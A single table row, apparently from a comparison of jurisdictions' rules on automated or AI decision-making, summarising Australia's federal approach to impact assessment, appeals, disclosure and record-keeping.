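| Australia, federal | Impact assessment for some uses | Through existing appeals | On request, under existing law | General records law applies | Not routine |
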